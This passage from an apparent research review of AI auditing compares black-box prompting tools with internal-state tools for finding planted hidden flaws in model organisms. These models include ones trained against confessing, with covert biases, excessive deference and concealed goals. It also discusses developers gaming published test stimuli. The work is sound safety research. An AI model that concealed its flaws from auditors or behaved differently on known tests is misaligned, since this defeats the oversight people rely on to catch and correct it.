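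With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. One tool gave the target plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format (58.0%). Another had the target write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the opening words of the target's answer (51.6%). When the auditor had to use the same three techniques without the second model, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than with chat. So the variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the techniques, though the auditor also saw more answers when the second model wrote the prompts. These techniques can't be used on some commercial models.

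Tools that read or altered the models' internal states did worse than the best black-box tools. They helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3%. Even the gains from the best black-box tools mostly disappeared for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession.

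The experiment also shows that what an auditor finds depends heavily on the ideas it starts with. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, a program that builds test conversations from written suggestions. Most of the suggestions were about high-stakes sabotage. They made the auditor more likely to identify excessive deference to users (41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, 17 without) and less likely to identify a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 with, 60 without).

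Other comparisons help explain why internal access helps in some audits and not in others. In *Pando* (2026), black-box prompting did at least as well as every internal method when a model explained its decisions truthfully. When the explanations were missing or false, some internal methods did better, especially those that use gradients to trace which inputs affect the answer. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result for 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. Black-box audits found a bias more often when the model stated it more often (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one made them worse at finding age bias.

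If black-box audits succeed mainly when a model's text reveals its bias, they may miss biases that the text doesn't reveal. A well-chosen cue conflict provides evidence without an explanation from the model, because the model's choice shows which cue it followed. However, the auditor must already have that cue in mind to design the test.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how researchers train the flaw into a model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that arises on its own. The auditor also knows that every AuditBench model has a flaw, while a real auditor has to allow for there being none. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a design in which GPT-6 Astra, with only a calculator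 and the models' outputs, audits medical prediction models, some with a planted flaw and some without. Including models without a planted flaw makes it possible to count false alarms.

### Where outputs are the better evidence

Patients and customers receive a model's answers, not its internal states. An auditor who relied on the depth probe described earlier would have approved a vision-language model that got more than half of the vertical conflicts wrong. The same is true of the authorship models. When internal evidence and behaviour disagree, behaviour is the correct measure of how a system performs, at least on the inputs tested. The company's filters prevent an outsider from isolating the model, but they are also part of the system people use.

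Outsiders can also run black-box tests on closed models and check each other's work. Törnberg and Schimmel questioned the usual interpretation of political audits, and Wolff and Wolff questioned that of shape bias, without needing anyone's permission.

Publishing the exact stimuli makes this kind of check possible but also lets developers train on them. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor can guard against this by publishing the procedure and some examples, then building new cue-conflict stimuli for each audit.
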